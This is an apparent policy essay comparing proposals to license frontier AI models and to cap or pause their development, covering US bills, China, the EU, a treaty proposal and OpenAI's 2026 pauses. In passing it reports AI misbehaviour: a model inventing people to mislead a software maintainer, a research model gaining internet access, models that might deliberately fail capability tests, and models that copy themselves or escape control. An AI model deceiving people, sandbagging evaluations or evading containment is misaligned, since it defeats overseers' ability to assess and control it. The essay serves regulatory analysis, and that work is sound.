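Nuclear reactors traditionally needed one permit for construction and another for operation, which resembles approving a training run and then the finished model. The second decision can come after a company has spent the money to build. A utility on Long Island finished the Shoreham reactor in the 1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion, but a long dispute over evacuation plans kept it from ever operating commercially. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for both permits together before they build. An AI developer can't do quite the same, because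 nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained.

The standards differ for a good reason. A patient who takes a drug gets the benefit as well as the side effects, so the FDA can sensibly weigh the two. People who live near a reactor bear its risk mostly so that other people can have electricity. In 1987, a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider a company's costs when deciding what adequate protection requires. A frontier model that could help start a pandemic is more like the reactor, since most of the people at risk would not be its customers.

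### The American proposals

Amodei's June proposal compared frontier models to aircraft. Anthropic's draft bill came four months later, and the company told reporters that the bill represented the policies it had advocated since June. Three bills in Congress go further than the draft, and all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| | Who tests | What has to happen before release | Who can stop a model |
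|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | No approval | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by the government | No approval | The Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Approval | The Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests against government standards | The Commerce Secretary |

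Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and one Republican, comes close because it would require models to meet government standards and let the Commerce Secretary stop their release. The FRONTIER Act would mainly license the inspectors. Anthropic's draft is the least like aircraft regulation, under which an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA approves it.

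None of these is law, and all are new. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their discussion draft on 2 December, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January.

The next Congress will be friendlier to the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators, 11 of them Republicans, and the support of about 30 House Republicans. So far, one House Republican has backed the SAFE AI Act and none has formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although three sponsored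 the original in July.

### Who would need a licence

California tried to regulate models by size. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it did not require them to obtain a licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one. States then moved away from liability and towards requiring companies to publish their safety plans (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

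The FRONTIER Act's July text sets duties according to the size of both the model and the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on a new model by the day it is deployed. The bill adds duties for larger companies, based on their size over the previous three years.

| Class of developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main extra duties |
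|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, hire an annual auditor, register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Let a licensed verifier assess the whole company |

A company has to meet both tests to enter a class. This spares small companies the expense of a verifier, but revenue is a poor guide to the danger from open-weight models, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn little. Such a developer could spend $20 billion on a dangerous model and avoid the verifier because its revenue was only $3 billion, even though it couldn't withdraw the model after release.

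One clear advantage of regulating the company is that the rules can cover models nobody plans to sell. The July text applies its assessments to a developer's internal use, and the SAFE AI Act would require evaluators to test a model before the company deploys it internally. The MONITOR Act's central requirement, approval at release, does not by itself cover such models.

### What companies would hand over

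Under the July text, a verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and computer systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to report any serious limits on its work. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. Every three months, the developer would also send officials a summary of the risks from models it used internally.

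These provisions would fix some of the weaknesses in the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the company decides what evaluators may study or publish. They would also concentrate sensitive information, because the verifier and the regulator would hold descriptions of each company's weakest points. Foreign intelligence services would want these descriptions. The bill requires secure handling of the reports, but this becomes harder as more people see them.

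### Who tests, and who pays

According to Bot Mutiny, evaluators under Anthropic's draft would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft would have 72 hours to report it. But evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any standard. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

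The record of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis gives good reason to take that prediction seriously. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. Even without a contract tying the fee to the rating, an agency that was too strict could lose the next job.

Verifiers would have more to lose under the July FRONTIER text. Officials would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This threat works best for failures that show up quickly. A verifier that overlooked a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year would probably never be caught. The developer would also still choose which verifier to hire.

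A regulator could remove that choice. Duflo and colleagues (2013) reported an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which officials randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which an independent body would accredit and fund evaluators.

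The SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the testing. Schiff had also praised the idea of putting monitors inside companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), though the MONITOR Act uses private verifiers. Supporters of private verifiers reply that the necessary tests do not exist yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner piece supporting an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, argues that competing verifiers would invent them.

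Competition might well produce better tests, but it might also produce easier ones, which customers who want approval will prefer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private testing industry. A mixed system seems best, in which government staff run the tests that decide whether a model is released and private groups compete to develop new tests. Officials already have access to secret information about weapons, and private verifiers may not.

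Private testing can also fail when the regulator delegates too much. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the work on its behalf. Late in development, Boeing changed a flight-control system so that it could push the nose down much harder based on readings from a single sensor, and did not fully explain the change to the agency. The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval throughout, but it did not know enough about the system to use that power. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

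### What a model would have to show

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, verifiers would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, much as the FDA does with drugs. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. The verifiers' own methods would then largely serve as the standard, and two verifiers could reach opposite results on the same model.

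The SAFE AI Act would have the government write the standards. In their September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy groups also asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Anthropic's draft would not give the Commerce Department the power to write standards. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, as saying that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

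The standards will be hard for anyone to write. Aviation engineers can test whether a wing bears one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, but evaluators can't yet test whether a model would help one terrorist in a million. A useful standard for AI would therefore probably specify the quality of evidence required. For example, it could require that independent experts spend a stated number of hours trying to bring out a dangerous ability, and that outsiders fail to break the safeguards for a stated period. The regulator would have to raise these requirements as attackers improved.

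### Deadlines, and what silence means

The length of a review matters more for AI than for most products. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, followed by version 5.1 and, in November, version 5.2. If each had needed a ten-month review, Mythos 5 would have reached customers in April 2027, when Anthropic would already have had at least two better models waiting. Until then, defenders would have had none of these models, while users of open-weight models would have faced no delay.

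A law that sets a deadline for the regulator must also specify what happens if the regulator misses it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint for regulation would let the release go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI, the testing centre, had enough staff to keep up.

Under a 1938 American law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied unless the FDA objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the company's evidence that the drug was safe and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Thalidomide left about 10,000 babies with severe birth defects, very few of them American, before doctors abroad discovered the cause. Congress abolished automatic approval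 in 1962.

Deadlines can cause trouble even without automatic approval. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for targets for review speed. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. But Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, a finding the FDA disputed.

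An AI regulator could have 30 days for a routine review and one extension if it gave written reasons. If it still had not decided, it could have to justify any further delay to a judge. This would keep companies from waiting indefinitely without letting a dangerous model go on sale just because its review was late.

Most new versions may not need a full review. Since 2024, FDA guidance has let manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe future changes in advance, along with how they will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The July FRONTIER text similarly separates ordinary updates from a "substantial modification", such as publishing the weights or letting customers retrain the model.

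Companies will be tempted to present new models as updates to approved ones. Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX as a change to a design first certified in 1967, which made the process quicker and kept many old features under old rules. A few weeks of extra training can change an AI model's abilities a great deal, even if the developer labels the result a minor version. Changes in test results, as well as changes in the product, should therefore trigger a new review.

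### Conditions after approval

A licence gives a regulator more choice than a ban because it can carry conditions. The FDA allows some dangerous drugs to be sold only through certified pharmacies or only to patients who have regular blood tests. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model only for security companies at first, require the developer to keep its weights private, or require monitoring that a less capable model would not need.

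The July FRONTIER text relies mostly on continuing supervision. A verifier would report at least every six months, and a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control. If the incident posed an imminent danger to life, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Breaking these reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. But six months is long enough that Anthropic could have released both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 between two reports.

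Congress would also have to decide whether a licence protects a developer from lawsuits. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that FDA approval shields the makers of high-risk medical devices from many claims under state law. A year later, it refused to give makers of brand-name drugs the same protection. The SAFE AI Act favours keeping developers liable, including for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability gives a company a reason to act on dangers the regulator missed.

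### Refusal and appeal

Under Anthropic's draft, officials could not block a model without a federal court order. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to the court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The company's wariness is understandable after June, but a judge with no technical training would have to weigh virology or computer security from scratch, and the model would stay on sale unless the court ordered otherwise. In a post on X that Hashim quotes, Calvin wrote that the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now, because it would also stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

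After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department make the first decision on whether to suspend a model's development or deployment, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. An earlier draft required a federal or state attorney general to go to court. The SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power, and its sponsors promise "due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

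Aviation law combines an emergency power with a fast appeal. The FAA can suspend a certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review that finding, and the board must answer within five days. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, after which either side can go to a federal appeals court. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have had a first ruling on the June order in about a week. An AI appeals board would need only a few members, all with security clearances and technical knowledge.

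### When the rules would begin

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continued, models would be able to complete tasks about 14 times as long by the time the rules took effect.

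The FRONTIER Act may be no quicker. Under the July text, the regulator has 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. Once the first suitable verifier gets its licence, the largest developers have a year to hire one. If everyone used the time allowed, a developer would hire its verifier about 18 months after the bill passed, and the first report could come six months later.

Some of this delay is unavoidable because a new agency has to hire people and hear from the public before it issues rules. But Congress could require developers to give CAISI access to their models from the first day. CAISI already tests models, so it would not need to wait for an industry of verifiers to develop.

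### China and the European Union

China already requires a form of approval. Since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice, officials test the model themselves by asking it questions and can demand changes, so the filing works much like a licence. The national internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

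The tests mostly check what the model will say. A 2024 technical document called for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of the acceptable ones. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

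China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of services without stopping its companies from building models close to the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence that approval prevents catastrophe. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt development that isn't, so they do not clearly apply when a company publishes model weights for people abroad. They did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, which had roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. They also show how easily officials who approve models can decide what content those models may produce.

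The European Union's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without the European Commission's permission. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

But the Commission can act afterwards. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before using these powers, it may hold talks with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. A developer that disobeys can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15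 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

The European system suits closed models, but a recall order would come too late for an open-weight one. The Act also largely exempts models used only for research before they go on the market, so an incident like OpenAI's could begin outside its rules.

### Capture by the leading companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Licences are especially vulnerable because they can keep out competitors. Between 1950 and 1974, the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start scheduled airlines and granted none. The established airlines charged high fares until Congress ended the system in 1978.

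The board was deciding whether the country needed another airline, and no one proposes a similar test for AI developers. A safety licence can still favour large companies because a review costs about the same for everyone. If a review costs $20 million, that is 0.2 percent of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion on development, but 10 percent for one that spends $200 million. The FRONTIER Act's classes largely avoid this problem, but they miss a small company with a dangerous model. Public funding for small developers' reviews would avoid both problems.

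According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023. Critics suspected that it wanted to shut out rivals. The events of 2026 suggest that regulatory capture could take another form. Anthropic wrote a bill that would let evaluators certify themselves and make the government go to court, rather than require a licence that competitors would struggle to get. A leading company may gain more from weak rules that replace stronger state laws than from strict rules that also apply to its competitors.

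The choice of regulator matters too. Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the agency because so many people thought that promoting nuclear power had compromised its safety regulation. All three AI bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. A separate agency would have fewer conflicts of interest, though it would take longer to set up.

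### Finding the staff

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that a single line among the July bill's definitions creates the official who would run the system. That official would have to write the rules for safety frameworks, for licensing verifiers and for deciding what counts as a substantial modification, most of them within 180 days.

Testing models before release would not need an enormous staff. METR's study of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks. If five companies each released six models a year, and each model needed four studies of that size, the studies would need about 70 full-time staff. By comparison, the NRC had around 2,800 staff in 2024.

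Few people can do this work, and the companies they would be checking can pay them several times a government salary. Congress could allow higher pay, as it has for some financial regulators, and fund it by charging developers fees, as it does with drug companies. The agency should receive the fees whatever it decides, but an agency that depends on them may still come to think of applicants as customers. Recruits who have worked for a developer will have useful knowledge, but they will often also own shares in it that they need to sell before they start.

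A regulator with too few staff will either take a long time to review models thoroughly or approve them after checks too light to show whether they are safe. This is a reason to start by licensing the few models most likely to be dangerous, and to check only a sample of ordinary updates.

### Favouritism

An official who can refuse a licence can punish a company for its politics. The existing American system has already raised this suspicion. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over how little they had revealed about their tests of frontier models.

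A licensing law could make it easier to prove that officials abused their power, though it would not remove the temptation to do so. If officials have to publish their criteria and explain each refusal, a company that is refused can show that they approved a rival's model with the same test results. The current alternative to licensing is a secret framework backed by export controls, although the bills' opponents compare licensing with a free market. Almost any published rule would protect companies better than the secret framework does.

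An independent commission might protect them further. By law, no more than three of the NRC's five members may belong to the same party, and members serve fixed terms. But these protections depend on presidents respecting them, and Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025. An appeal to judges is more dependable than the agency's design because a president can't dismiss judges.

### Models from abroad

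A national licence is weakest against open-weight models from other countries. The FDA can stop a shipment of pills at a port, and the FAA can keep an uncertified airliner from carrying passengers in America, but someone in Ohio can download Kimi K3.1 Pro in an evening. An attacker in another country can also use the model against targets in Ohio without breaking any American licensing law.

A licensing statute could still forbid American cloud companies to offer an unapproved model and forbid other companies to build products on one. The EU's duties already apply to foreign developers that put a model on the European market, including those that publish the weights of a model with systemic risk. Such rules would make careful companies avoid unapproved models, though criminals would still download them. Some foreign developers might submit their models for review to keep the careful companies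 as customers.

Delaying American releases would also narrow the gap between approved models and unapproved ones. In early December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed model. If each American release had to wait another 30 days and foreign developers kept their current pace, that gap would shrink to about 63 days. Defenders would have a month less with the better tools before attackers got something similar, unless the regulator let defenders use the models during the review.

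An American licence would still cover the companies that usually reach a dangerous ability first. If a review found that a new model could guide someone through making a pathogen, the government would probably have months before an open-weight model could do the same. It could use that time to warn DNA suppliers and to ask Beijing to keep the next Chinese model's weights private. A licence can't compel Moonshot or Z.ai to cooperate, so the United States would need an agreement with China to cover models like theirs.

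## Limits and bans on development

Some people want an agreement with China to cover training as well as release. If nobody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody can steal it, publish it or lose control of it.

Rules about release don't cover models that a company keeps for itself, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Containing a model after training is also much harder than preventing the training. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. In *The Closing Window*, he points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

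Even a government that destroyed every copy of the model could not prove to a rival that it had done so. Training leaves many copies on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

### Pauses, caps and bans

People use "pause" and "ban" loosely for several different limits.

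| Limit | What it forbids | What officials have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named capability | Any model that can do a particular thing | What the model can do, which may be clear only after training |
| Cap on training compute | Training runs above a set number of operations | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| Limit on pace | Improving models faster than a set rate | How much better each model is than the last |
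| Temporary pause | Some or all training, until a date or condition | Whether work has stopped, and when it may restart |
| Indefinite ban on superintelligence | Building AI far beyond human ability | Which training run might produce it |

In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, which armies had barely begun to use. This ban on a named capability has worked. But an engineer who builds such a laser knows what it is for, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may discover a dangerous ability only when the model is finished.

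A ban on developing superintelligence would only work alongside one of the other limits, because officials can't test a model that doesn't exist. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

The most detailed plan for a worldwide limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Barnett, Aaron Scher and two MIRI colleagues. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it, and that it could then wipe out humanity. They don't fully defend this view in the paper, but they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, which might last decades.

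The United States and China would run the agreement through a small executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible. Its rules would depend on the size of the training run:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |

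The upper limit that Scher and colleagues propose is a hundredth of the trigger in the FRONTIER Act. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The limit would therefore prevent anyone from training even these 2025 models again, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, but they describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators should revise.

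Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A much higher limit would be easy to evade. If each chip does 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, 260 chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three months, while 16 would need about four years.

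Governments could register new chips fairly easily, since only a few factories make them. To find the chips already sold, they would use sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers, spies and inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the world's total.

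Inspectors in the data centres would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Training a large model usually involves thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question. But when training uses reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. The plan is to develop chips with tamper-resistant monitors and to give inspectors continuing physical access until those monitors work.

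Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. One that tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then other efforts to disrupt the work. Barnett says these efforts might include military force in extreme cases. A threat of force against a country with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, and both leading AI powers have them. An agreement between the two would last only if each could check that the other was complying and still preferred the halt to a race.

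Either country could also leave the agreement and quickly start a forbidden training run, because the chips would still exist. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that quit might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues accepted having less warning so that people could keep using that AI.

The proposal is to lift the restrictions once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible but vague, so a country that wanted the halt to continue could say they had not been met.

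### Twenty-seven times as much in three years

A compute cap limits how many operations developers use, but not how well they use them. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then

effective training after *t* years = cap × 3<sup>*t*</sup>

Effective training here means the number of operations that today's methods would need for the same result. At a threefold gain each year, it reaches 27 times the cap after three years. A permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would then produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today, well above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The 16 chips that anyone may own need four years to do 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training today, but after three years of such gains they could achieve the same result in less than eight weeks.

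Threefold is the low end of the estimates that *The Closing Window* cites. The high end is 60-fold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 times the cap | 9 times | 27 times |
| 10-fold | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 60-fold | 60 times | 3,600 times | 216,000 times |

A halt would probably slow these gains, because researchers often need large experiments to learn whether a method works at scale. But the agreement would still allow people to run existing models, which can help with the research.

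Negotiators could lower the cap each year to compensate. With a threefold gain each year, it would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> after three years. A year or so later it would reach 10<sup>22</sup>, the size of run that the agreement would at first let anyone do without asking. Officials would then be monitoring university laboratories and small companies, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

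Their remedy is to stop the research that makes training more efficient.

### What researchers could no longer do

The agreement would forbid research that makes general-purpose models more capable and research that would defeat the monitoring, such as ways to spread one training run across many small sites. Work on specific uses, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research.

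It is hard to tell in advance which research will make general-purpose models better. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in a 2017 paper on machine translation. By one estimate, it cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, a gain that would ordinarily take about two years. A rule that exempted work on translation software might have allowed it.

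Safety research can also be hard to classify under a ban. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to train a model, partly to make AI do what people want. The technique also helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. An inspector could reasonably have classed it as alignment work or as forbidden work.

Much of the burden would fall on people who had done nothing dangerous. A graduate student who found a cheaper way to train models could not publish it, and might break the law by looking for it. In the United States, a ban on publication would also be a prior restraint. In 1979, the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

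Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and say they take no pleasure in proposing it. Research restrictions are the least tested part of their plan, and a compute cap would not last many years without them.

### How governments could lose the option

The agreement was a plan for 2025. *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, lists 15 developments that could make such a halt much harder or impossible. Barnett sorts these developments by how easily governments could reverse them.

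| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new kinds of AI that need far less compute; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing models that can survive and copy themselves without people |
| Difficult | Chips that nobody can trace; chip factories in many more countries; training across scattered sites; research restrictions that fail; heavy dependence on AI; a world with more rival powers |
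| Possible | Ways to fool chip monitors; lobbying by AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to punish violations |

Some of these obstacles make others worse. If training becomes more efficient, for example, each hidden chip matters more. Talk of a treaty could lead governments that expect a ban to stockpile chips beforehand. Military data centres are another obstacle, since a country may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into them even if they contain nothing forbidden.

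Barnett is especially worried about models that can do AI research. Limits on human researchers would achieve little if models could continue the research without them, and officials would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. METR already thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, a treaty that left every existing model running might no longer be enough.

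Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett wants governments to preserve the option to restrict AI development now. They could do this without stopping anyone from training a model. For example, they could require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. The United States and China could also tell each other where their large data centres are.

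The argument against flooding a canyon too soon also applies here, and it supports these preparations better than an immediate halt because they leave governments free to decide later. One drawback is that a system that tracks every AI chip would also help a government restrict access to AI for reasons other than safety, and such systems are rarely dismantled.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin immediately for systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

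Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

The pause has no fixed end. A later Congress that disliked AI or the new department could prolong it for years by refusing to pay for enough staff. If Congress wants a temporary pause, it could set an end date and require another vote to extend it.

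The definitions matter even more. Stan reports that the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, required only that a system match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that models on sale in 2026 already meet that standard.

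The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Read literally, this definition could cover existing models. Claude Mythos 5 invented people to mislead a software maintainer, and experts who used Mythos Preview to plan catastrophic attacks said it saved them time. The new department would need to say how much help or deception is too much, a question companies and regulators have struggled with all along.

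Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill as individuals, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wanted "a more measured approach". Democrats will control both houses in January, but without enough votes to override a veto.

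In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a different bill that would halt construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill would slow the growth of computing power in America, but companies could still train stronger models in the data centres they already have.

### Limiting the pace

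The SAFE AI Act is more flexible. Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Violators would face civil penalties, according to the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors.

AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. If a limit allowed only one doubling a year, the same growth would take about two and a half years. That would give hospitals more time to replace old machines and evaluators more time to study each model.

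But a company may not know how good a model will be before training it, and a model may deliberately fail the test that measures its progress. Someone would also have to decide how to combine hacking, biology and research ability into one rate, or set a limit for each. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would help with part of this. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the act would have CAISI track how models develop later models, and let federal evaluators ask companies how much of that work nobody reviews.

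The two main rules in SB 27, a California bill, do not require measuring a model's capability. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. From April 2027, they could use only a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research. They would also have to wait for a set period after changing a model's weights before using the model to automate that research, though they could sell it to customers in the meantime.

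The delay is a clever way to slow the cycle in which models build better models, and it has little effect on customers. The percentage cap is weaker than it looks, because a company that triples its total computing power can triple its research and stay within the same percentage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says the bill might also allow absolute limits on capability and let the government decide how they change. Both commentaries support the bill, and Lifland and colleagues advised one of its co-sponsors.

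### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's two brief pauses in 2026 are small-scale examples of stopping development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

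A company can stop a model only if it knows everywhere the model is running. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before resuming work, it also removed live internet access from frontier training runs and had its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A pause achieves much more when it gives people time to make such changes than when it only delays the same work.

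During a pause, a company can still use its chips to serve customers. That makes the pause cheaper, but it also makes cheating harder to spot, because an inspector who saw a busy data centre would still have to find out what it was doing.

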